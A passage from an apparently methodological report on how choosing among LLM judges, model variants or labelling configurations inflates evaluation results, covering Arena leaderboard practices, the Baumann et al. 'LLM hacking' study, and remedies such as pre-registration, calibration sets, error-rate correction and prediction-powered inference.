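Yang and Chen applied it to developers who privately test several variants of a model and submit the best. In a comparison against a fixed rival, testing 27 variants whose scores had a correlation of 0.86 left about as much room for luck as testing 5 independent variants. At a correlation of 0.42, the 27 were equivalent to about 19 independent variants.

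These formulas require the correlation between whole scores. How often evaluators or models err on the same items is easier to measure, but the two figures can differ widely. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on two sets of questions, MMLU and GSM8K. The variants' results correlated at 0.90 across all the items, but their overall scores correlated at only 0.46. GSM8K, a set of maths problems, supplied under 9% of the items but half of the overall score. Because it was small, it caused 91% of the random variation in that score, and the variants agreed much less on it than on MMLU. Using 0.90 in the formula would have given an estimate less than half the true gain from choosing.

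The error can also be in the opposite direction. The correlation between scores rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects as randomly chosen, as well as the questions within them. The right correlation depends on how the score is computed and on which choices could have come out differently.

A judge's random mistakes on single answers mostly cancel out when averaged over several hundred answers, but its general leniency does not. A longer test would measure the 16-point gap between Judge A and Judge B in the earlier example more precisely, but would not close it.

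### Stopping early and asking again

A company that tries judges one at a time and stops at the first pass gets the same result with less work. If the judges are independent, an unsafe chatbot still gets a pass 67% of the time. The company tries an average of 3.4 judges for an unsafe chatbot and 1.1 for a safe one.

How much a published pass should change a reader's mind depends on what else the reader knows. If the company can prove that the pass came from the first judge it tried, the odds that the chatbot is safe rise 4.5-fold, because there were no other verdicts to hide. If it can prove that the pass came from the third judge after two fails, the odds fall about 14-fold. A reader who knows only that some judge passed the chatbot has to allow for every possible order of verdicts, so the odds rise only 1.5-fold. A regulator deciding whether to allow this way of testing needs to know how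 often it lets unsafe chatbots through. That rate is 67%, however quickly the pass came in a particular case.

Rerunning the same judge is a weaker form of shopping because it exploits the judge's randomness but not its fixed bias. If one judge's score for the chatbot varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs gains about 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the best of five independent judges in the earlier example. A judge that is 10 points too strict will still be far too strict on every run.

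The same holds for verdicts on single answers. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how strongly its errors correlated between runs. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. If false passes followed the same pattern, choosing the most favourable of five runs would raise a false pass rate of 20% to only about 22% with a Qwen3 judge and about 31% with a MiniMax judge.

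The company gains little by rerunning the whole test and keeping the best total, since lucky and unlucky verdicts largely cancel within each run. It gains more by rerunning only the answers that failed and keeping any pass, since every lucky verdict then raises the total. With a MiniMax judge, 100 harmful answers would get about 31 passes this way instead of 20, and a longer test would not reduce that share.

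### Many models and one evaluator

A developer can also keep the evaluator fixed and vary the model. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns these human votes into scores, but the mathematics of choosing the best result is the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test many variants there and publish only the best. It traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. The abstract of the paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

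How much this practice inflates scores is disputed, and both sides have a stake in the answer. In their summary of findings, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

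The table of expected maximums shows how much the variants must differ for each of these estimates to hold. A gain of 100 points from the best of 10 requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and a gain of 50 from the best of 20 requires about 27. LMArena's 11 points from the best of 50 requires only about 5. Singh and colleagues also collected some real evidence by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, which confirms that the gap was luck, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from it. If the margins, roughly 21 points either way, are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20.

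A spread of 27 or 65 points is therefore too large to be voting noise alone, so the variants must differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objects that the simulation mixes these real differences with luck, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The effects of quality and luck can be separated. Suppose that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and voting noise has one of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the best of 10 variants scores about 34 points above the average variant. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance, so about 28 of those points come from quality and 7 from luck.

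This answers only part of the criticism. The 28 points are genuine only as a measure of what Arena's voters like, and a variant can please those voters without being better at anything else. A developer allowed one submission also cannot choose among variants. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants and choose one.

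New votes partly correct for the luck. Votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant had no influence on the choice, so the choice doesn't bias them. If the site keeps the old votes in the calculation, the bias shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. LMArena's 11 points at 3,000 votes would fall to between 6 and 7 after another 2,000 votes, and to 5.5 after another 3,000. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several variants and see the results privately. Arena marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, but the policy doesn't specify how many.

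Fresh votes do not help if the developer puts several near-identical models on the public leaderboard and leaves them there. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each copy to an extra lottery ticket, because it collects its own votes and so has its own chance of scoring high by luck. They simulated votes using Arena's published scores as the models' true quality, and adding a single copy moved some models up seven or more places. Small gains in score can move a model that far because the models are closely matched, with the top model winning only 58% of its votes against the twentieth. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models.

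Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. If a developer submits two identical copies, the first-ranked copy gets its own score and the other cannot beat it, so the second copy adds no extra chance of a high score. The developer has to pick its top model before the votes come in, just as the company in the example could have named its judge in advance.

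Luck plays an unusually large role on Arena because different voters judge each variant. Yang and Chen found almost no correlation there between the errors of models from the same developer, so the factor $\sqrt{1-r}$ is close to 1. On a fixed benchmark, all the variants answer the same questions, which usually makes their errors more correlated. But selection inflates those scores too, even if no developer tests privately, because readers look at whichever model came top.

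Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and checked how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the size of the subset, they put the average excess at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. This inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

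On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the top two of 173 models tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute 0.9 points of that score to luck, and the correction lowered both models to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

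## How often shopping can produce a chosen conclusion: the LLM hacking study

The calculations so far assumed error rates for hypothetical judges. Baumann and colleagues tested real research questions by having language models do text-labelling tasks from published social science. They counted how often someone who could choose among the models and prompts could reach a false conclusion, and found that it was nearly always possible when every configuration was available.

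### How the study worked

Social scientists often label thousands of texts and then compare two groups of them. A researcher might label each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. If a language model does the labelling, its errors carry over into the comparison. A company that compares two chatbots by their share of harmful replies runs the same kind of test.

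Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers, and 85 of them recommended this use of language models. Of those 85, 48 ignored validation, which means checking a model's labels against trusted ones.

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, on topics including jokes, hate speech and political ideology. They ran 18 models, from a very small version of Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, with five to seven prompts per task. They reused prompts from earlier research where possible and had another model paraphrase these to supply the rest. The models produced 13 million labels.

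Baumann and colleagues used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. About half of the groupings, such as those by the author's party or sex, came from the original datasets. They generated the rest automatically by splitting the texts by keyword, by length or at random. They ran each test with the human labels and again with the labels from each configuration, and treated the result from the human labels as correct. A difference counted as an effect if it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the groups were the same.

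### Risk and feasibility

The study has two main measures. Risk is the chance that a configuration picked at random leads to a wrong conclusion. Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives the particular wrong conclusion that someone wants. For a single hypothesis, let $L(\varphi)$ be 1 if configuration $\varphi$ gives that wrong conclusion and 0 if it does not. Then, with $n$ configurations,

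$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\varphi} L(\varphi), \qquad \text{feasibility} = \max_{\varphi} L(\varphi)$$

Risk applies to an honest researcher who picks one reasonable configuration and keeps it. Feasibility applies to a shopper who can try them all.

| Wrong conclusion | Risk with GPT-4o | Feasibility, seven best models | Feasibility, all 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a false effect | 26.3% | 69.7% | 94.4% |
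| Hiding a real effect | 31.7% | 68.1% | 98.1% |
| Reversing a real effect | 4.3% | 19.9% | 68.3% |

Feasibility is so much higher because a shopper had about 90 configurations per task and needed only one to produce a false effect. Averaged over the 18 models, the risk of a false effect was 29%. At that rate, eight or nine configurations that erred independently would produce at least one false effect 94% of the time. By this rough measure, shared errors made the 90 configurations equivalent to only eight or nine independent ones. The 35 or so configurations of the seven best models were equivalent to about four, which was still enough to produce a false effect for most hypotheses.

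Baumann and colleagues also calculate an overall risk by averaging the rate of false effects with the rate of missed or reversed real effects. It ranged from 31% for GPT-4o to 50% for the smallest Llama. A risk of 50% is very poor, since always reporting "no difference" would give the same score, and random labels scored 53%. Larger models did better mainly because they missed or reversed fewer real effects. The smallest Llama missed 59% of them and reversed 16%, while GPT-4o missed 32% and reversed 4%. Both found false effects about 26% of the time.

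The models' estimates of effect size were also often inaccurate. Even when GPT-4o correctly found an effect, its estimate was within 10% of the size found with human labels in only 2.7% of cases.

### How accurate labels can mislead

A judge can be equally accurate on two groups and still make them look different, as the earlier example of two equally harmful chatbots showed. With enough texts, this can produce a false effect even if the judge labels nearly everything correctly. Suppose that two parties' manifestos each contain 1,000 sentences, of which 300 are right-wing, and that a judge labels 95% of the sentences in each correctly. If it mislabels 50 left-wing sentences as right-wing in one manifesto and 50 right-wing sentences as left-wing in the other, it counts 350 right-wing sentences in the first and 250 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a million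 tries, so the researcher would report a highly significant difference between the parties even though their manifestos contain the same number of right-wing sentences.

Real errors are rarely so lopsided, but the study contains milder cases. On one task about the relevance of tweets, a configuration scored 96% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, and still had a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an "error profile", which then affects every estimate based on the model's labels.

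Risk also varied widely by task, sometimes in ways a researcher wouldn't expect. GPT-4o led to wrong conclusions for 2% of hypotheses about jokes, but for 52% of those about where eleven-year-olds imagined living at 25. Wrong conclusions were most common when the result from human labels was borderline. When that result just missed significance, the risk of a false effect approached 70%.

### Why rewording a prompt still helps a shopper

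Baumann and colleagues found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions. This figure is an average over many hypotheses. A shopper usually cares about only one, and rewording the prompt might still change the conclusion for that one.

Suppose a researcher tries two prompts on ten hypotheses. Prompt A gives wrong conclusions on hypotheses 1 to 3, and Prompt B on hypotheses 4 to 6. Each prompt has a 30% risk, so the choice between them explains none of the variation in risk. But a researcher who can switch prompts can get a wrong conclusion on six of the ten.

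The figure also leaves out most of the effects of rewording a prompt. It covers only whether the prompt included worked examples and how detailed it was, and the statistical model behind it explained 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions. That model treated labelling accuracy as a separate factor, although a better prompt can raise accuracy. An LLM's F1 score differed by more than 10 points on average between its best and worst prompts for a task.

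*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a test on attitudes to abortion in which the language model Mistral labelled 37.1% of texts as "against" when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. A researcher could have defended either prompt, but both results were well below the 67.5% in the human labels.

### Asking for a second configuration

A sceptical reader might refuse to believe a result unless two configurations agree on it. Baumann and colleagues counted how often a shopper could still meet that demand using only the seven best models:

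| What the shopper must show | False effect | Hidden effect | Reversed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
| Two prompts on the same model | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |
| Two models with the same prompt | 61.1% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

Requiring two configurations to agree achieves little because the shopper chooses which two to show. With seven models and five prompts, there are 105 ways to pair two models on the same prompt. Thomas and colleagues make the same objection to robustness checks in general, since researchers decide which checks to run and which to report. Restricting the choice of models worked better. Among all 18 models, requiring two to agree lowered the feasibility of a false effect from 94.4% to 89.8%, while allowing only the seven best lowered it to 69.7%.

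Baumann and colleagues also suggest reporting the results of all reasonable configurations. Dallas Card, in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, doubts that anyone can say which configurations are reasonable, and points out that running them all could be expensive. A shopper could also influence the result by choosing which configurations to count as reasonable.

### How far the figures hold

The study's weakest point is that it treats human labels as the truth. Two groups can differ slightly without the difference being significant in a sample of human-labelled texts. Card cites Andrew Gelman's view that almost everything in social life is somewhat associated with everything else, so some of the "false" effects may be real.

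For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues tested whether the effect from the model's labels differed significantly from the effect from the human labels. Among the false effects, it did so in only 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the model's labels may have moved a borderline result just across the 5% significance threshold. The figures for false effects therefore probably overstate how often a model's labels produce a difference where there was none.

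The evidence that a shopper can choose the answer is stronger, because it does not depend on which answer is true. Among hypotheses where human labels showed no effect, at least one configuration also found no effect for 99.2%, and at least one found an effect for 94.4%. A shopper could therefore have obtained either answer for at least 93.6% of these hypotheses. For the seven best models, the same calculation gives at least 65%.

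Card also questions the hypotheses that Baumann and colleagues generated automatically. Few researchers would have reason to compare long texts with short ones, and a keyword used to divide the texts might influence the model's labels. Card would have made more use of the random splits, where any apparent effect is false by design. Card expects that a shopper limited to good models and sensible prompts would find it much harder to hide a large, well-known effect, such as the gap between Republicans and Democrats on many issues.

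The headline figures also include very small models that few people would now choose. Card suggests that the easiest way to shop is to try several weaker models and keep the most convenient result. This fits the study's results, in which reversed effects fell sharply when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models. Even those seven are now old, and the study capped every answer at 20 tokens (roughly 15 words), which left no room for written reasoning.

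A parallel study by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and others also found that changing the model could change published results. It appears to be larger by some measures, since the anonymous notes page *LLM Annotation Evaluation* lists 15 models, 14 published studies and more than 300 million labels. According to Card, the models' estimates generally clustered together, with some extreme outliers. A shopper could therefore choose an outlier that a researcher picking a model at random would usually miss.

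### Tests on newer models

Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026 on two tasks where they knew the right answer without human labels. In one, the models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so presumably none were. In the other, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day should have had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

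Thomas and colleagues tested each model with 11 configurations, some of which pushed it towards the wrong answer. One prompt described the second day as a follow-up, when healthier substitutions might mean fewer calories. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Among models that gave usable answers, at least one configuration succeeded for 12 of 19 on the reviews and 15 of 18 on the diaries.

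These thresholds are low. With 100 pairs of diaries, a significant result would require the second day to come out lower at least 59% of the time. Only 2 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached that level, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest models also did better on the reviews, where no configuration succeeded with any of the last five released. No configuration succeeded on either task with Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent model.

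Shopping therefore looks much harder here than in the study by Baumann and colleagues, though this test was far smaller and had one hypothesis per task. The small sample also made significance hard to reach. A result of 55% is well within chance for 100 pairs but would be clearly significant for 1,000, so someone with a large dataset could exploit a bias that this test was too small to reveal.

### LLM hacking and p-hacking

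P-hacking, also called fishing, means running many analyses and reporting the best. Baumann and colleagues treat LLM hacking as a separate problem. A p-hacker changes the analysis, for example by excluding some participants, while an LLM hacker changes the labels that go into it. A researcher can do both, and the risks add up.

Card considers LLM hacking simply a form of p-hacking, arguing that the texts are the data and that having a model label them is already part of the analysis. The chance of a false result grows with the number of tries in either case, which supports Card's view. But the distinction between the two matters to a reviewer, who could rerun the published statistics on the published labels and find nothing wrong.

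A dishonest researcher could also shop among human annotators by rewriting their instructions or recruiting different people. Baumann and colleagues think the cost makes this impractical on a large scale. By contrast, they paid about $520 in total for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to label 145,277 texts with several prompts each.

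## Fixing the evaluator before seeing results

A company that names one judge before it has any verdicts has nothing to choose among afterwards, so a pass keeps its full weight as evidence. Pre-registration means putting that choice, along with the rest of the plan, in a dated public record before the results exist. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Label a calibration set.
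3. Compare candidate judges on it.
4. Name a primary evaluator, the one configuration that will give the official verdict.
5. Freeze and date the whole configuration.
6. Run it once.
7. Report every other run as a sensitivity check.

### Stating the claim

"Our chatbot is safe" is too vague to test. "At least 95% of its replies to these 1,000 requests contain no usable harmful instructions" specifies what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many.

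If the judge's instructions define success differently from the claim, the company can get a confident verdict that doesn't test the claim. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared two AI customer-service agents, one running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agent did 9 points worse on retail tasks when judged by the final state of the shop's database, but the judge GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better.

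Under its prompt, the judge had to decide whether the agent had followed the shop's policy, which forbids using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent broke that rule in every conversation and the GPT-4o agent broke it much less often, but the database check didn't test for this. Almost a third of the judge's written reasons for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited the rule, while none of its reasons for rejecting GPT-4o's did. A company can catch this kind of mismatch between the judge and the check by reading a few dozen rejections from a trial on items that it won't use in the real test.

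### Labelling a calibration set

*MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, describes a workable way to check an AI judge. Two clinicians independently label 200 random cases, spread across medical specialties and across predicted successes and failures, using the same rubric as the judge. The judge's verdicts are then compared with the agreed labels. If the sample includes extra cases of one kind, the results need to be weighted back to the real proportions.

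If the clinicians often disagree at this stage, the claim or the rubric is still too vague. If the judge passes 90% of the labelled items but only 74% of the full set, the labelled items were probably too easy.

The set also needs enough items that should fail. If 77% of a chatbot's replies are safe, a random 100 will include only about 23 unsafe ones. A false pass rate measured on 23 items is uncertain by 16 to 20 points either way.

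Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation, which found that fewer than 8% of those that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

It is possible to estimate how reliable judges are without any labels, but the estimate means something different. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, model the chance that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ as

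$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

Here $s$ is a model's quality and $\gamma_k$ is how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality. The method estimates both from the judges' comparisons alone. Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that $\gamma_k$ describes how sensitive a judge is to the ranking the method inferred, not whether the judge is correct. If most judges favoured long answers, the one that favoured them most consistently could get the highest reliability score.

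### Choosing the best judge is also a selection

Developers often improve a judge by trial and error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that runs the judge on expert-labelled items, measures its agreement with the experts, changes the prompt in response to mismatches, and repeats. Its example goes through six rounds. Each round can fit the prompt more closely to those items, so the final agreement figure tends to be too high.

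Picking the best-scoring of several judges also overstates its accuracy. Suppose ten judges are each 80% accurate and make independent errors. On 100 labelled items, each judge's measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the ten will therefore look about 86% accurate, although it is no better than the others. If the judges' errors were correlated at 0.5, it would look about 84% accurate.

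The remedy is to calculate the reported figure on fresh labels. The company could label 200 items, choose a judge using 100 of them, and publish that judge's accuracy on the other 100. In this example, that accuracy would average 80%, and the drop from 86% would show how much of the first figure was luck. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting a judge's prompt after glancing at its disagreements with the labels makes those labels unfit for measuring the judge's error.

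Choosing a judge this way still helps a little. In the LLM hacking study, Baumann and colleagues found that picking whichever of 18 models performed best on human labels lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 points, compared with always using GPT-4o. GPT-4o was already the best model in 49% of cases.

Besides accuracy, the company should check whether a judge's verdicts follow its own rubric, since equally accurate judges can differ greatly in leniency. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges score answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning turned off. Some of this unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the judges were instructed to consider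 how much each criterion mattered for the subject. But if 90% is unexplained, a reader can learn little from the rubric about what the verdict measures.

The company should write down its rule for choosing the primary evaluator before it compares the candidates. For example, it might choose the most accurate evaluator and break ties by the lower false pass rate. If it names two primary evaluators, it can still choose between them later, and a reader may notice that its report cites one for some results and the other for the rest.

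### Freezing and dating the plan

The frozen plan should cover every part of the judge's configuration, along with the test items, the pass mark and the method of analysis. It should state default settings explicitly, because a provider can change them. The answers under test should be frozen too. In *SGHA* (2026), a study of software that proposes research problems, five judges received the same rubric and response format. The researchers ran the judges only after freezing all the proposals, and hid which method had produced each one.

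Outsiders need to be able to check when a plan was made. Li saved a plan to a private repository, along with file hashes (short codes that change if a file changes), before sending the judges any requests for the main tests. Li acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than a public record with an independent timestamp.

Even a public record can't rule out that the company secretly tried several judges first. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose pre-registering the use of the next language model to be released. Nobody can have tried that model on the data beforehand, although someone will still have to measure its error rates once it is out.

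### Running once and reporting the rest

Li's main test needed 8,750 verdicts on the work of coding agents from each of four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653. Li had not yet read any of that test's verdicts, so the results could not influence the decision about how to proceed. Li based the main analysis on the other three judges, reported Claude's partial results separately, and did not substitute another model.

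A company that had already read the verdicts could use the same outage as an excuse to drop an unfavourable judge. Li therefore logged every departure from the plan and what results were known at the time. Any company that pre-registers a test should do the same.

The plan also needs a rule for unreadable verdicts. Li's rule was to ask once more and, if the answer was still unreadable, count it as a rejection. Without such a rule, someone could rerun only the failures until they passed. A reader can check for missing verdicts by comparing the number reported with the number planned. Verdicts may not be missing at random. Gemini's first 15 failed requests all came from nine of the 250 software problems, though the main patterns remained when Li repeated the analysis without those nine.

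The report should also list every other run as a sensitivity check, including runs that used early prompts or rejected judges. These runs don't change the primary verdict, but they help readers decide how much to trust it. If the primary evaluator gave a more favourable result than nearly all the others, readers have reason to ask how the company chose it.

### When a model version disappears

A provider may retire or alter the model behind a pre-registered judge. Li later had three judges re-evaluate 100 of the same pieces of code, and they repeated 86% to 91% of their verdicts. Li could not tell whether the changes came from model updates or ordinary randomness. The company should save the judge's raw outputs because it may be unable to reproduce them. Using a model with downloadable weights reduces this risk because the company can keep its own copy.

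If the company has to replace the judge, it can run the new one on the existing calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires no new human labels. The company should then write a new dated plan and rescore the old chatbot with the new judge.

### Several claims or several configurations

Sometimes a company wants to make several claims at once. Suppose it compares a new chatbot with the previous version on five kinds of harm. The p-value for each is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equally safe:

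| Kind of harm | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Weapons | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 |
| Self-harm | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 |
| Privacy | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Copyright | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Four of the five differences are significant at the 5% level. But by the same arithmetic as for five judges, there is a 23% chance of at least one significant difference even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which leaves only the result for fraud significant. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by five, the next with 5% divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This leaves the results for fraud, weapons and self-harm significant. Both methods keep the chance of any false claim to at most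 5%, and Holm never finds fewer real differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

Both can be too strict when the tests use the same items, because the results then tend to rise and fall together. Arawjo recommends alternatives that account for this, such as the Romano–Wolf method, but only when there are at least 30 items.

These corrections work for a list of separate claims, but not for a single claim that any of five judges could evaluate. They guard against luck in the sample, and a lenient judge's advantage does not come from luck.

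Reporting every result, as Baumann and colleagues suggest, works better when a single claim has several defensible configurations, provided the company lists them in advance. A company that needs one official verdict must still name a primary evaluator.

### Removing the gain from a lenient judge

A calibration set can also correct the score itself. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, so the false pass rate is 1 minus the specificity. The observed pass rate mixes correct passes with false ones, just as the measured share of harmful replies mixed correct flags with false ones in the earlier formula. Solving for the true pass rate gives

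$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Suppose that 77% of a chatbot's replies are safe, and that the company could use either a strict judge or a lenient one:

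| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Observed pass rate | 74% | 85% |
| Corrected pass rate | 77% | 77% |

Switching to the lenient judge would raise the uncorrected published score by 11 points but would not raise the corrected score. The lenient judge overstates the safety of any chatbot whose true pass rate is below about 95%. The strict judge overstates safety only when the true pass rate is below about 67%, and understates it above that.

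The correction depends on measuring the judge's error rates accurately. If the company mistakenly measured the lenient judge's specificity as 0.70, the corrected score would be 80%. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that allows for error in the calibration set as well as in the test. By their formula, with 1,000 test replies and a calibration set of 100 safe and 100 unsafe replies, the strict judge's corrected score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The margin for its raw score would be about 2.7 points, which doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

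Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten replies of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. For the strict judge in this example, about 140 of the 200 calibration replies should be safe ones.

The correction removes the systematic gain from choosing a lenient judge but not the gain from luck. If the company calibrated five judges and published the highest corrected score, it could still gain a few points by chance, so it needs to name a primary evaluator before seeing the results.

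### When the system being judged changes

If a judge is calibrated only once, its measured error rates may not apply to later versions of a chatbot. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but Li found that these often change.

Li took 35 public coding agents that had each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. Three judges decided whether each fix solved the problem, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of automated tests. The judges passed failed fixes from some agents far more often than from others. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the judges, passed 7.5% of one agent's failed fixes and 95% of another's.

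On the same problems, the judges approved fixes that had failed the tests 21 to 26 percentage points more often when they came from the more capable half of the agents than from the less capable half. Li found the same pattern in a follow-up with eight configurations of a different coding agent. The tests used as the standard are imperfect, but a review of a sample of the disputed fixes by another model gave no sign that mistakes in the tests explained the pattern.

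Li then calibrated each judge on an older version of an agent and used those error rates to correct the score of its successor. Across 60 comparisons, the correction raised the average error in the measured difference between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5, and it increased the error in 59 of them.

This follows from the formula. Suppose a new chatbot's unsafe replies are more convincing, so the strict judge's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70 while the true pass rate stays at 77%. The observed rate rises 2.3 points, from 73.9% to 76.2%. The correction divides this rise by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.70 on the old version, giving an error of 3.3 points. With a weak judge and a divisor of only 0.25, the error would be about 9 points. In Li's comparisons, the typical divisor was between 0.19 and 0.38.

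Reusing old error rates would do less harm with a better judge. In Claude Opus 5.5's partial results, it raised the average error only from 3.5 points to 5.2. The judges also could not run the code, which made their task unusually hard. But a company cannot tell whether old error rates still apply without labelling some of the new version's answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the company has to label new answers anyway, it can use them more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on every answer with human labels on a random sample of them. For a pass rate, the estimate is

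$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{H} + \lambda\,(\bar{Z}_{\text{all}} - \bar{Z}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the human pass rate on the sample, and the two $\bar{Z}$ terms are the judge's pass rates on all the replies and on the sample. Suppose people pass 76% of 200 sampled replies, while the lenient judge passes 84% of those replies and 85% of all 1,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 76 + (85 − 84), or 77%. The judge's leniency cancels out because it raises both of its rates. The PPI++ refinement sets λ from the data, close to 1 for an accurate judge and close to 0 for a useless one. When λ is close to 0, the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

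The benefit depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. If their correlation is $\rho$, then $n$ labels among $N$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

labels used alone. For both judges in the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.45, so 200 labels are worth about 310. The margin of error falls from 5.8 points with human labels alone to 4.7. Both margins are smaller than the 8 points from the sensitivity and specificity correction, which makes sense only when the company can reuse labels from another system and has reason to believe that the judge's error rates carry over.

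Arawjo's software package evalstats, released in September 2026, applies prediction-powered inference to nine common statistical tests. In the accompanying paper's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests on a judge's scores produced the most false differences when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". This is probably because random errors affect every group equally, whereas a judge that agrees closely with people can still favour one group, as in the example of the two manifestos. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but one biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false differences about 37% of the time.

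Arawjo also tested the method on 860 real essays by students learning English, written on four topics. Six LLM judges scored the essays, and their average scores agreed fairly well with those of trained raters (kappa = 0.66). Without correction, the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019). After correction with human scores for 30 essays per topic, the p-value was 0.31, close to the 0.47 obtained from human scores for all 860 essays. Arawjo picked these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a false finding can happen but not how often. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of human-scored essays, the test found a false difference 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

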